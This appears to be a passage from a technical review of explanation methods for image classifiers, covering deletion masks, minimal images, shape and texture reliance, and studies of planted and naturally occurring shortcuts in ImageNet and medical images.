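The same could happen with deletion curves. If one photograph loses its label after 5% of its pixels are deleted, another after 20% and a third after 60%, their average curve slopes gently even though each photograph lost its label abruptly. A gentle average curve is therefore not evidence that the classifier relies equally on all parts of each picture.

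Some abruptness is also built into the definition of a minimal deletion mask, because the prediction stays above the cutoff if any part of the region is left in place. The definition does not specify how far confidence falls, but the human results show that it can fall a long way even when the evidence is good.

The amount of the image removed still matters. The human search reduced the side length of crops by 20%, which removes 36% of their area. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, shrinking a network's crop by two pixels removes about 9% of the area of a small crop and 2% of a large one. People do not stop recognising objects after such small changes. In smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10, adding crops to the training images and using standard regularisation made fragile crops less common but did not eliminate them. Failing after a change that people can hardly see is therefore a real weakness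 of networks, although it need not involve a shortcut.

### What people can name in a minimal image

People and networks differ more in what their crops contain than in how sharply their recognition drops. Srivastava and colleagues mapped the minimal images for people and the fragile crops for networks on six pictures from the 2016 study. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was below 6% in every picture. In a picture of an eagle, people's crops were centred on the head and wing, while the network's contained mostly background. The eagle is not typical, however, since most of the fragile crops across ImageNet lay within the object.

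Ben-Yosef, Assif and Ullman (2017), in *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images*, asked people to label what they saw in minimal images, such as a horse's head or part of a man in a suit. People consistently identified about eight elements in each image, such as an ear or the knot of a tie, even though a horse's eye might occupy only one or two pixels.

To find what a small reduction destroyed, Ben-Yosef and colleagues compared each minimal image with a similar but unrecognisable version and looked for a missing part or relation, such as a piece of contour or the point where two contours meet. They then tested some of these relations directly. In one test, they recoloured at most four pixels to match their neighbours, so that the horse's eye was no longer a dark spot. Many such edits significantly lowered human recognition. A dark eye is a sensible thing to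 look for in a horse's head, though a classifier that responded this way might well have been called brittle.

They also built a program that locates these parts, given what the crop shows. Its overlap with human labels averaged 0.48 when it used only simple relations such as position, and 0.62 when it also used relations found by comparing minimal images with their reduced versions. Two people's labels overlapped by 0.78. The arrangement of parts therefore carries information that is not in a list of their positions.

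In the kitchen videos, people relied mainly on the hands and the objects being handled, while the model relied more on other objects in the scene. This difference is informative, unlike the size of the recognition gap, because a model that recognises "wash" from the surrounding kitchen is more likely to fail in other settings than one that uses the hands and the plate.

People's failure to name the content is harder to interpret. People could not recognise most of the minimal patches that Fonaryov and Lindenbaum found, which the two researchers attribute to the short list of classes. People in the 2016 study had to identify an object from everything they knew, while the networks only had to choose among ten classes, for which a much smaller detail can be enough. An early version of Fonaryov and Lindenbaum's experiment included both cars and trucks, and the networks often stopped predicting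 one of two such similar classes when the patches were small. A wheel is a real part of both vehicles, so it cannot distinguish them. A feature can therefore be nameable and belong to the object without being a reliable cue for one particular label.

### Cropping is different from deleting

Cropping keeps one region of an image, which is usually enlarged to fill the network's input. Unlike deletion, cropping needs no filler for the removed pixels, but it discards the object's surroundings and changes its apparent size.

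The two operations can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same region. *What takes the brain so long* notes that one object usually contains several minimal images, each recognisable by itself, so people can still recognise the object when part of it is hidden. A horse's head may be a minimal image, but covering it in a photograph of the whole horse leaves the legs, body and tail visible. For people, a minimal image is therefore usually sufficient but not necessary for recognition.

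The human experiments show that people's recognition normally drops steeply when a minimal region is reduced slightly, but not that people stop recognizing a horse when one small patch is removed from an otherwise complete photograph. A network that fails this way cannot rely on other cues as people seem to. People might also depend on a single part for finer distinctions, such as between two kinds of monkey that differ mainly in the muzzle, so a fair comparison would use people choosing among the same labels.

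### Shape, texture and regions that look meaningless

A region may look meaningless to people because it holds a kind of feature that they don't use. In an influential test with images such as a cat with an elephant's skin, people tended to go by shape and standard convolutional networks by texture. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, show that scores from this test are unstable. The usual score is the share of correct shape answers among all correct shape and texture answers, so a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right gets the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

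In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead weakened one kind of feature at a time. They showed 20 people 800 photographs from 16 categories, each for 200 milliseconds. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. They used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape, an edge-preserving smoothing filter to reduce texture, and greyscale conversion to remove colour. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

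| Recogniser | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, though better training reduces this reliance. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people.

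But the interventions were not equally strong. By their own measures, shuffling the 6 by 6 grid left about 18% of the shape information, while the filter left about 52% of the texture. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to correct for this. They measure how well simple hand-built features separate the categories, using the ratio $J$ of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is then

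$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{edited}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring, which removes texture, than from warping, which disrupts shape. They take this as evidence that the networks rely more on texture. But they had also replaced shuffling with warping, because shuffled pieces create hard edges. Four of the five networks already lost more from blurring in a first comparison without matched damage, so the new edits may explain part of the reversal. Blurring also weakens shape. It remains unsettled whether local shape or texture matters more.

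The dispute matters less for small regions, since a small patch can hold either a piece of contour or a sample of fur. The basic ResNet50 did fairly well with pieces covering 11% of the picture and badly with pieces covering 3%, which suggests that much of the evidence it uses fits in areas between those sizes. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* similarly reports that, for networks trained on sketches, the features needed for reliable recognition span at most 4 to 5% of the image.

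A small region that people cannot recognize may therefore contain a genuine cue, such as the curve of a handle or the grain of a feather. This explanation does not fit every case. Local shape cannot explain why a classifier still answers "traffic light" when only a patch of empty sky remains. Scattered single pixels, from which people could rarely name the class, preserve hardly any contour or texture.

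Whether a cue is meaningful also depends on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images relied more on colour, while those trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. A small discoloured area of skin may look unremarkable to most people but be the first thing a dermatologist would examine.

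## Experiments with shortcuts planted on purpose

Nobody knows for certain what an ordinary classifier relied on, so its explanations are hard to check. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut. They add a mark, a background or a colour cast to the training images of one class, train a classifier, and confirm that it relies on the addition. Then they check whether an explanation reveals it.

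The confirmation is needed because a classifier may ignore a planted mark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, take unmarked images that the classifier does not assign to class $j$, add the mark that went with $j$ in training, and count how often the answer changes to $j$:

$$\text{score} = P\big[\hat{y}(x \text{ with mark}) = j \;\big|\; \hat{y}(x) \neq j\big]$$

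If adding a tag to 100 X-rays changes 90 of the classifier's answers to the tag's class, the score is 0.9. A classifier counts as relying on the shortcut if its score is above 0.85, and as normal if it scores below 0.1 for every class and every mark.

A high score means that adding the mark to images of other classes can make the classifier assign them the label associated with the mark. The classifier may still recognise images of the marked class without it, so the score does not show that the mark is necessary. Testing that requires removing the mark from images of that class.

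### A tag that users do not suspect

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers on X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees, and photographs of dogs. They planted three shortcuts: a small hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. In the hand data, for example, the tag appeared only on X-rays of children in the pre-puberty group.

They tested three kinds of explanation, none of which looks for a necessary or sufficient region. Four gradient-based importance maps show how sensitive the class score is to small changes in each pixel. TCAV measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept the user defines with example images. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction.

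When the image contained the tag and the researchers knew to look for it, the gradient maps highlighted it fairly well. Their similarity to an ideal map marking only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88, where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. But the maps also highlighted the tag for classifiers that ignored it. The table gives the similarity to the ideal map for tagged dog photographs.

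| Map | Classifier that uses the tag | Classifier that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Plain gradients even produced a map closer to the ideal for the classifier that ignored the tag than for the other one. The methods separated the two classifiers better on hand X-rays, where Integrated Gradients scored 0.67 and 0.46. Deletion masks should raise fewer false alarms of this kind. Removing a tag that the classifier ignores does not lower its confidence, so a search that penalises area should leave the tag out of the mask.

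Detecting an unsuspected shortcut is harder, because the user may only examine images without the tag, where no map can highlight it. On untagged images, the maps for a classifier that used the tag differed from those for a normal one, with similarities of only 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the four methods. But someone auditing a single classifier has no normal version to compare it with, and the maps for two separately trained networks could differ this much for other reasons.

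Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some were warned about possible shortcuts. Whether or not they had been warned, participants gave classifiers that relied on a shortcut a median rating of 4 if they saw only the predictions, and 3 if they saw SmoothGrad maps or influential training images. They rejected these classifiers, with a median of 2, only when they were shown TCAV results and had been warned.

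The maps therefore made people more hesitant, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a hospital from using a faulty classifier. A deletion mask might be easier to interpret than a noisy gradient map because it marks a definite region, but a person would still have to notice that the region should not affect the classification.

### Shortcuts spread over the whole image

The blurred background was much harder to detect than the tag or the stripes. All four gradient methods struggled to show that the classifier relied on it, and TCAV failed even when the researchers tested for blur directly.

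A background blur used as a shortcut would also cause trouble for deletion masks, because the result would depend heavily on the removal operator. If the operator blurs pixels, deleting an already blurred background changes almost nothing, so the mask would miss the shortcut. On an image with a sharp background, the same operator would add the shortcut. Replacing the background with a flat colour would remove the blur, but also the background's content.

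A colour cast is even harder to isolate because it also covers the object. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) compare it with two other shortcuts in small pictures of clothing pasted onto photographic backgrounds. Each version uses one shortcut, which is either a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. The shortcut matches the type of clothing in 50, 80 or 95% of training images, compared with the 10% expected by chance with ten types.

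To find out what a classifier uses, the experiments test it on the clothing alone and on the shortcut alone, then subtract the second accuracy from the first. The difference compares how well each suffices on its own, but doesn't show whether the classifier needs either. When the shortcut was a square, a ResNet18 was more accurate on the shortcut alone than on the clothing alone at all three strengths, even when the square had matched the label only half the time. When the shortcut was a background or tint, this happened mainly at the highest strength.

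A tint could also produce a small sufficient region and a large necessary one. Almost any patch of a tinted picture shows the tint, so one patch might be enough to keep the label. Changing the label would then require removing nearly every tinted patch. If the sufficient patch lay on a shirt, the shirt would look like a genuine cue even though the classifier was responding to the tint.

### Training a classifier to have better-looking maps

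Dembinsky and colleagues mainly asked whether training a classifier with outlines of the object can correct it. Some of their training methods penalise importance maps that highlight anything outside the outline. Another adds training images that show only the object.

Penalising the maps raised the share of importance inside the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on images with randomly assigned shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on the object alone raised this accuracy more, by an average of up to 4.8 points, but improved the maps less. It worked best for squares and strongly correlated backgrounds, which the outline can exclude, and less well for tints, since the cut-out clothing is still tinted.

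A mask that lies on the object is weaker evidence of a genuine cue if the developers trained the classifier to produce such masks. This concern is greatest for gradient maps, because the training used gradients. The improvements carried over less well to maps made by hiding parts of the image, which are more similar to deletion masks.

Faithfulness scores did not reliably improve when accuracy did. In one case with the corner square, a combination of the training methods made the classifier more accurate when shortcuts were assigned at random, increased its reliance on the clothing, and shifted its maps towards the clothing, but the maps' faithfulness scores fell. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps had shifted further towards the clothing than the classifier's behaviour had. The original maps could score well because they correctly marked the square.

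### How often the mark appears in training

Planted shortcuts can also show how a model's reliance on a mark grows as the mark becomes more common. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained small networks to distinguish CIFAR-10 images of dogs, ships and cars. They varied the share of dog training images with a coloured square in the corner from 0 to 100% in 17 settings.

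As more of the dog training images included the square, networks soon began to label ships with the square as dogs. They still recognised dogs without it until nearly all the dog training images had it. Over a wide range of proportions, the square could therefore make a network label a ship as a dog even though the network did not need it to recognise a dog.

This suggests that deletion masks for the same shortcut could look quite different on different images. In a photograph of a dog with the square, either the animal or the square is enough for the label "dog", as in the rule "beak OR eye", so the smallest deletion mask has to damage both. In a photograph of a ship that the network calls a dog because of the square, deleting the square should be enough to change the label. This is only a prediction, because Bacha and George did not compute deletion masks, but it suggests looking for shortcuts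 first among the images a classifier gets wrong.

Some mistakes come from the absence of a mark. In another experiment, Bacha and George put a red square on training images of sheep but not on those of cows. The network then often labelled sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, since the image contained no square. A deletion mask would also miss this shortcut because it can only remove what is in the image.

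Their own method finds the square by looking at the training images. It first measures how similarly a training image and a test image would change the network's weights $\theta$:

$$S = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}},\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{test}}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network's error on an image. If $S$ is positive, a small training step on the first image should also reduce the error on the second. The method then calculates how $S$ changes with each pixel of the training image. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

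In the CIFAR-10 experiment, as the square became more common, a larger share of the most important training pixels lay inside it. Each setting used only five test images, with ten training images for each, but the trend matches the changes in accuracy. The method needs access to the training data, which outside auditors often lack.

Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Hide and Seek*, also vary how common the shortcut is, but measure how much the classifier still relies on other features. They added a solid block, with a different colour for each class, to between 0 and 100% of the training images in two datasets, one of celebrity faces and one of everyday scenes. Their method uses a separate model that links images and text to find the patches that best match a named concept, such as a smile. It then masks those patches and records how far the classifier's confidence falls. This is a deletion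 test, but it selects the region by its meaning and does not look for a minimal one.

As classifiers came to depend on the block, masking the named concepts had less effect. The average effect correlated with a measure of how well the classifier performed without the block, at 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. TCAV showed no significant relationship on either set. These correlations come from only 11 settings, and any quantity that declined steadily as the block became more common would also have correlated strongly. A classifier that relies on the block may also be less confident on images without it, which leaves less confidence for a mask to remove.

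Still, the approach could help detect unsuspected shortcuts, because nobody has to identify the shortcut in advance. If hiding every feature that should matter barely affects a confident prediction, the classifier may be using something else. Hiding the features one at a time is not enough to show this, because the classifier may have several genuine cues that can replace one another.

### Locating a marker by editing it away

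Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, come closer to testing deletion masks. They study classifiers that receive an image and a text. In one dataset, a 3 by 3 pixel marker in the corner of a handwritten digit picture indicates the digit 0 and appears in 2% of the pictures. In another, a hospital token printed on an X-ray indicates "abnormal" and appears in 6% of the studies.

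Counterfactual modality attribution uses generative models to propose small edits to the image and the text, to find one that changes the classifier's label. It accepts an image edit only if the new label stays the same across several slightly different reconstructions of the edited image. In one example, removing a corner marker changed the label from 0 to 7, the digit actually shown. In another, removing a hospital token changed the label from "abnormal" to "normal".

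This method resembles using a generative model to remove parts of an image in search of a necessary region, although an edit may also add evidence for another label. The edited area closely matched the planted shortcut, with an overlap (shared area divided by combined area) of 0.97 for the marker and 0.84 for the hospital token. The researchers started with at most 15 examples of each kind for the digits and 10 for the X-rays. They kept only those in which the classifier followed the shortcut despite contradictory evidence, which are the images where removing the marker is most likely to change the answer.

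None of these planted-shortcut experiments uses a standard search for a minimal deletion mask. The closest method is EAGLE, which Hasić and colleagues include as a competing method. It looks for regions that are both sufficient and necessary. Its overlap with the planted image shortcuts was only 0.11 for the marker and 0.07 for the token.

EAGLE may have found the shortcuts despite these low scores. A region that contained the whole marker but was nine times as large would also have an overlap of 0.11. Overlap is a strict test for very small markers, so it would help to know how often the region contained the marker and whether deleting the rest of the region mattered. Without that information, the result does not settle whether deletion masks can find a planted marker.

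Hasić and colleagues also try to detect shortcuts that nobody has specified. Their method measures how much each prediction depends on the image, the text, and the combination of the two, then flags unusual predictions. The hospital token raised the image's average share from 19% to 78%. At one threshold, the method flagged every image shortcut it was tested on and none of the images without shortcuts.

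This works partly because the planted shortcuts are rare. If half the abnormal X-rays had the token, heavy reliance on the image would look normal. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts may escape detection. The method also has no direct equivalent for image-only classifiers, since it depends on detecting a shift between image and text.

### Evidence that spreads inside the network

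An input mask shows where editing the photograph affects the classifier's answer, but the evidence from that region may move elsewhere as the network processes the image. Wang and Lu study this with two datasets that have known shortcuts. Waterbirds places birds on land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, the background and an object that often appears with a certain type of car.

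They start with a pair of images, one containing the shortcut and one in which it has been removed or replaced while the bird or car stays the same. They keep only pairs in which this lowers the class score, before softmax, by at least 0.5. The network processes both images, and at each layer $l$ they record its internal responses, $h_l^+$ with the shortcut and $h_l^-$ without it. They then copy the responses at the shortcut's original location from the second image into the first:

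$$\tilde{h}_l = (1-M_l) \odot h_l^+ + M_l \odot h_l^-$$

Here $M_l$ marks the grid positions or patch tokens that correspond to the shortcut's location in the image. The network then computes a new class score from this mixed state. Wang and Lu do this swap at each layer separately, starting from the original responses each time.

Two measurements describe what happens. Locality is the share of the total difference between $h_l^+$ and $h_l^-$ that still lies at the shortcut's original location. Withdrawability is the share of the shortcut's effect on the class score that the swap reverses:

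$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l^{\text{swap}}}{z(x) - z(x^{\setminus q})}$$

where $z(x)$ is the score with the shortcut and $z(x^{\setminus q})$ the score without it. Suppose these scores are 8 and 5. If a swap at an early layer lowers the score to 5.3, it reverses 90% of the effect. If the same swap at a later layer lowers it only to 7.7, it reverses 10%.

Wang and Lu define lock-in as withdrawability staying at or below 0.2 for three tested layers in a row. The table shows how often lock-in occurred, how often locality declined before withdrawability did, and where in the network lock-in began, on a scale from 0 (the first tested layer) to 1 (the last).

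| Dataset and network | Locality declined first | Lock-in | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 84.7% | 90.8% | 0.61 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/16 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 0.57 |
| UrbanCars, ResNet-50 | 79.6% | 86.2% | 0.66 |
| UrbanCars, ViT-B/16 | 82.9% | 89.4% | 0.62 |

In most cases, information about the shortcut first spread to other locations while a swap at the original location still worked. Later, the swap mostly stopped working. By then, the positions that correspond to a bird may contain information about the water behind it.

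Some of this follows from how the networks are built. A vision transformer usually computes its answer from a separate class token, which collects information from the image patches. Wang and Lu never swap that token, so swapping patches after the last layer cannot change the answer. The ResNet-50 result is more informative because that network averages over all grid positions at the end, including the background.

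They also use the measurements to correct classifiers. A small network predicts the best layer at which to correct each image, and a second one reconstructs what the responses at the shortcut's location would have been without it. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 75.8% to 93.8%. Correcting every image at the same layer, the one that worked best on the validation images, gave 91.4%. On UrbanCars, the corresponding accuracy rose from 47.7% to 77.3%, compared with 73.9% when every image was corrected at the same layer. These gains suggest that the layer at which the correction is made matters, but the method needs a mask of the shortcut and cannot discover shortcuts itself.

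### What this means for reading an input mask

*Inference Dynamics* measures a cue's effect by removing the cue from the image, so that removal reverses the whole effect by definition. A later attempt to remove the cue from its original location inside the network often fails. The claim in the paper's full title that classifiers keep using cues "after they are removed" refers to this removal inside the network, not to deletion from the photograph.

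A deletion mask can therefore correctly identify which pixels to remove without showing where the network holds the evidence in later layers. If deleting a patch of water changes "waterbird" to "landbird", the prediction depended on that patch, at least with the filler used. A heat map based on a late layer might highlight the bird for the same prediction, because information about the water has reached the bird's location. The two explanations would then seem to disagree about the cue, although they describe different stages of the computation.

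The same layers combine information from any cue, including a genuine one such as a beak, with information from the rest of the image, so spreading does not show that a cue is a shortcut. Wang and Lu studied only shortcuts. Comparing shortcuts with genuine cues of the same size would show whether shortcuts spread sooner or further.

### From a planted mark to an unknown classifier

The experiments with tags and corner markers show that explanations can locate a compact shortcut when researchers know what to look for or examine images in which the shortcut determines the classifier's prediction. Someone studying an unknown classifier instead starts with a compact mask and wants to know whether it marks a shortcut. The answer also depends on how often genuine cues produce compact masks, which experiments that plant only shortcuts cannot measure.

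Comparing mask sizes fairly would require planting genuine cues as well as shortcuts. Researchers could give some classes a small feature on the object that stays there in every setting, and give other classes a corner mark of the same size that stops matching the label in new settings.

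## Shortcuts found in ImageNet and medical images

When nobody has planted a shortcut, an explanation can only suggest that one exists, so researchers have to test whether the classifier uses it. The best-known example of such a shortcut is the source tag on photographs of horses.

### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 20 classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that applies a linear rule to statistics about small local patterns. The other was a deep network pretrained on ImageNet. Their average precision on horses was similar (80.5% and 81.6%), so the scores gave no reason to distrust either.

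The researchers then computed relevance maps, which divide a class score among the pixels by working backwards through the classifier. For the Fisher vector classifier, much of the relevance fell on a source tag in the bottom left corner of a photograph. About 20% of the horse photographs had such a tag.

A relevance map doesn't test whether a cue is necessary or sufficient for a classification, so they edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's prediction stayed the same. When they pasted the tag into a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". It had not labelled the picture "horse" without the tag, so the meadow alone was not the reason.

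Removing the tag showed that it was necessary for the label in that photograph, even though the horse was still there. That result alone could also mean that the edit had damaged the image. This is unlikely, because adding the tag to a picture with no horse produced the same label.

Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the classifier's relevance maps by similarity and found four strategies for recognizing horses. Two relied on the tag, one on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other signs of a riding competition. Because of the last strategy, removing every tag would not have fixed the classifier.

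The same grouping revealed a shortcut in the deep network that the researchers had missed when looking through the maps themselves. The network needs square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the border pixels. For aeroplanes this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence. Changing the padding strongly affected its output. A deletion mask that uses blur would probably miss these plain strips, as it would a blurred background.

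### Adding noise to core and spurious regions

In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for such cues across many ImageNet classes. They call a feature core if it is always part of the object, and spurious if it tends to appear with the object but is not part of it. A spurious feature in this sense need not be a shortcut, because it might still predict the label in new settings.

To find the features, they used a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, whose neurons often respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 classes, they chose the five neurons in the second-to-last layer that contributed most to the class score. Five crowd workers per neuron looked at the images that activated it most, along with heat maps, and judged whether it responded to the main object or to something else. The majority judged 160 of the 1,160 features spurious, including all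 five for each of the classes "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

The heat maps then served as masks on 65 training images per feature. Given an image $x$ and a mask $m$ with values from 0 to 1, the corrupted image is

$$x + \sigma (z \odot m)$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. Core accuracy is the share of images a classifier gets right with noise on the spurious regions, and spurious accuracy is the share with noise on the core regions. A classifier that relies on the object should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. Singla and Feizi chose noise to avoid the problems with black patches.

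An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the drake photographs correctly. Adding noise to any one spurious feature, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while adding noise to any one core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. The water therefore affected the network more than the head did, but the network may still have used the bird, because the body was still clear when the head was noisy.

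The noise was also weak enough to leave the content recognisable, so the test measures how sensitive the classifier is to a region, not whether the region is necessary. Accuracy could fall because the classifier relied on the water, or because it processed the speckled water as something else.

Averaged over classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. But classes differed widely. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on one such feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core feature.

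### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use a stricter standard in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the classifier predict the class when the object is absent. They test this on real photographs, which avoids the artefacts that masking and noise introduce.

Their search also starts from a robust network. It splits the score of class $k$ into components that capture how the training images of that class differ from one another:

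$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x) + \text{constant}$$

For "hummingbird", one component measures how strongly an image shows a bird feeder, which is visible in about 15% of the training photographs. The program changes a plain grey image to make this component as large as possible. If the result shows a feeder but no bird, and the network confidently classifies it as a hummingbird, the feeder is probably a harmful feature. After two people checked the candidates, 322 features in 233 classes remained.

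Neuhaus and colleagues then searched a collection of nine million photographs for images that contained the feature but not the object. Four ImageNet classifiers labelled bird feeders "hummingbird", graffiti "freight car" and eucalyptus plants "koala". They gave the label "hummingbird" even to some feeders with a bee on them, although "bee" is an ImageNet class. Ordinary test accuracy would not reveal most of these errors.

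Their Spurious ImageNet dataset contains 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They score a classifier by its AUC, which here is the probability that it is more confident in the class for a random test photograph of that class than for a random photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1.

The robust network scored 0.63. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.80 when trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and 0.91 when first trained on a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. That version has separate classes for some of the spurious features, including bird feeders, which may explain part of the improvement.

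Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that at least two of the four classifiers had labelled with the class, so the dataset consists of difficult cases. These scores therefore do not show how often a bird feeder causes a classifier to err, and the dataset is better suited to comparing classifiers.

They also tested deleting the spurious components' positive contribution to the class scores inside the network. The robust network's score rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Some of the new errors were on photographs in which cropping had cut out the object, such as a hockey puck, so the network had previously classified these correctly only because of the context.

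A feature can be harmful even when the classifier doesn't need it to predict the label. In a photograph with both a hummingbird and a feeder, either may be enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird", so the feeder would not stand out in a deletion mask. As with the planted squares, the shortcut should be clearer in a photograph that the classifier gets wrong, such as one of a feeder alone.

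### The dog and the leash

*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* has much weaker evidence for its claim that a mask covering a dog and its leash reveals shortcut learning. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) repeat the claim in a follow-up paper, *EXP-CAM*. The claim rests on one mask, which shows a region sufficient for the classifier's prediction.

The mask may include the leash for reasons other than the label, because the method also tries to reproduce the network's internal responses to the full photograph. Suhail and colleagues found that the mask keeps nearly the whole image when reproducing these responses is the only goal. They also adjusted the penalties for each picture. In their examples, which use several networks, the weight of the penalty on mask area ranges from 5.3 for a jackfruit to 80 for a window shade.

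Even if the leash raises the classifier's confidence in "dog", the classifier may not need it to recognize the dog. It would then be using the leash as context, as people do, and might make no mistakes on dogs without leashes. The same may be true of the bamboo in Carter and colleagues' panda photograph and the plate around their pizza.

A mask for a wrong answer is somewhat more informative. In one example from *Activation Matching*, the network classifies a wooden toilet seat as a paint brush, and the mask falls almost entirely on the seat's decorative print. The print is evidently enough to produce the wrong label, at least when the rest of the picture is masked. Showing that the print caused the mistake would still require testing the same seat without it.

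### Chest X-rays without lungs

In medicine, researchers often know where the evidence should be, so they can remove that region and see whether the classifier still works. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues did this for five conditions in chest X-rays in *Mask of truth* (2024). They trained some networks on whole images, some on images with the lungs hidden, and some on images showing only the lungs. They defined the lung region by either its exact outline or a box around it.

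AUC is the probability that a network scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, and guessing gives 0.5. Networks trained and tested with the whole box hidden still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and X-ray view reached 0.72 for pleural effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia.

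These networks learned from images without lungs, so their results show only that the rest of the image contains information about the diagnosis. Sourget and colleagues also tested the networks trained on whole images, to find out what an ordinary network uses. For all five conditions, these networks did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. When only the area inside the exact lung outline was visible, their performance on some conditions was close to guessing or worse.

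Signs of disease can be visible outside the lungs, since an enlarged heart lies between them and fluid can collect at their edges. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident to diagnose masked images. With the lungs hidden, the resident found two of 35 cases of the conditions. In both, the mask followed the exact outline of the lungs, so the heart and the edges were still visible. The networks were probably using cues that doctors do not use, although this was a small test with one reader, who also found some of the unmasked images hard to judge.

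A shortcut should also fail in a new setting. On X-rays from a different dataset, the networks trained with the lungs masked out scored only 0.51 to 0.63. But these X-rays were unmasked, so they differed from the training images in more than their source, and networks trained only on lungs did poorly too. Networks trained on whole images scored 0.56 to 0.72, well below their results on the original dataset. Masking can't explain that drop, but the result doesn't identify which cue failed.

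The same study shows that a mask on the right region can be misleading. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on photographs with the disc hidden scored 0.58 or lower, close to guessing, while those trained and tested on the disc alone scored 0.78. We would expect these results if the disc were a genuine cue.

However, doctors look at how large the cup is relative to the disc around it, and disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the disc-only networks separated the two groups perfectly. They take this as evidence that the networks rely on disc size. The networks may instead have used the ring of surrounding tissue, which was now visible only in the glaucoma images. In either case, a mask over the disc could not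 show which of its properties the network used.

### Shortcuts without a clear location

A classifier may also use a patient's sex as a shortcut, and people often cannot see where an X-ray reveals it. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for such cases. The cues in the images are natural, but the researchers created the correlation between sex and disease by choosing the training images. Their X-ray data had 4,975 images of women with pleural effusion and 4,975 of men without it, but only 25 of women without it and 25 of men with it.

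OSCAR compares three networks: the one under audit, one trained for the same task on balanced data, and one trained to predict sex. It divides the images into regions and ranks them by how important they are to each network. It then removes from the other two rankings whatever the balanced network's ranking can explain, and correlates what is left:

$$\rho = \text{corr}(e_{\text{audited}},\, e_{\text{sex}})$$

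A high $\rho$ means that the audited network and the sex predictor share a pattern of important regions that the balanced network lacks. On X-rays, $\rho$ was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it moved towards zero as more training images broke the link between sex and disease. In a similar experiment on hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, $\rho$ became negative. Achara and colleagues suggest that gender cues are localised in faces but spread out in X-rays, for example in the shadow of breast tissue.

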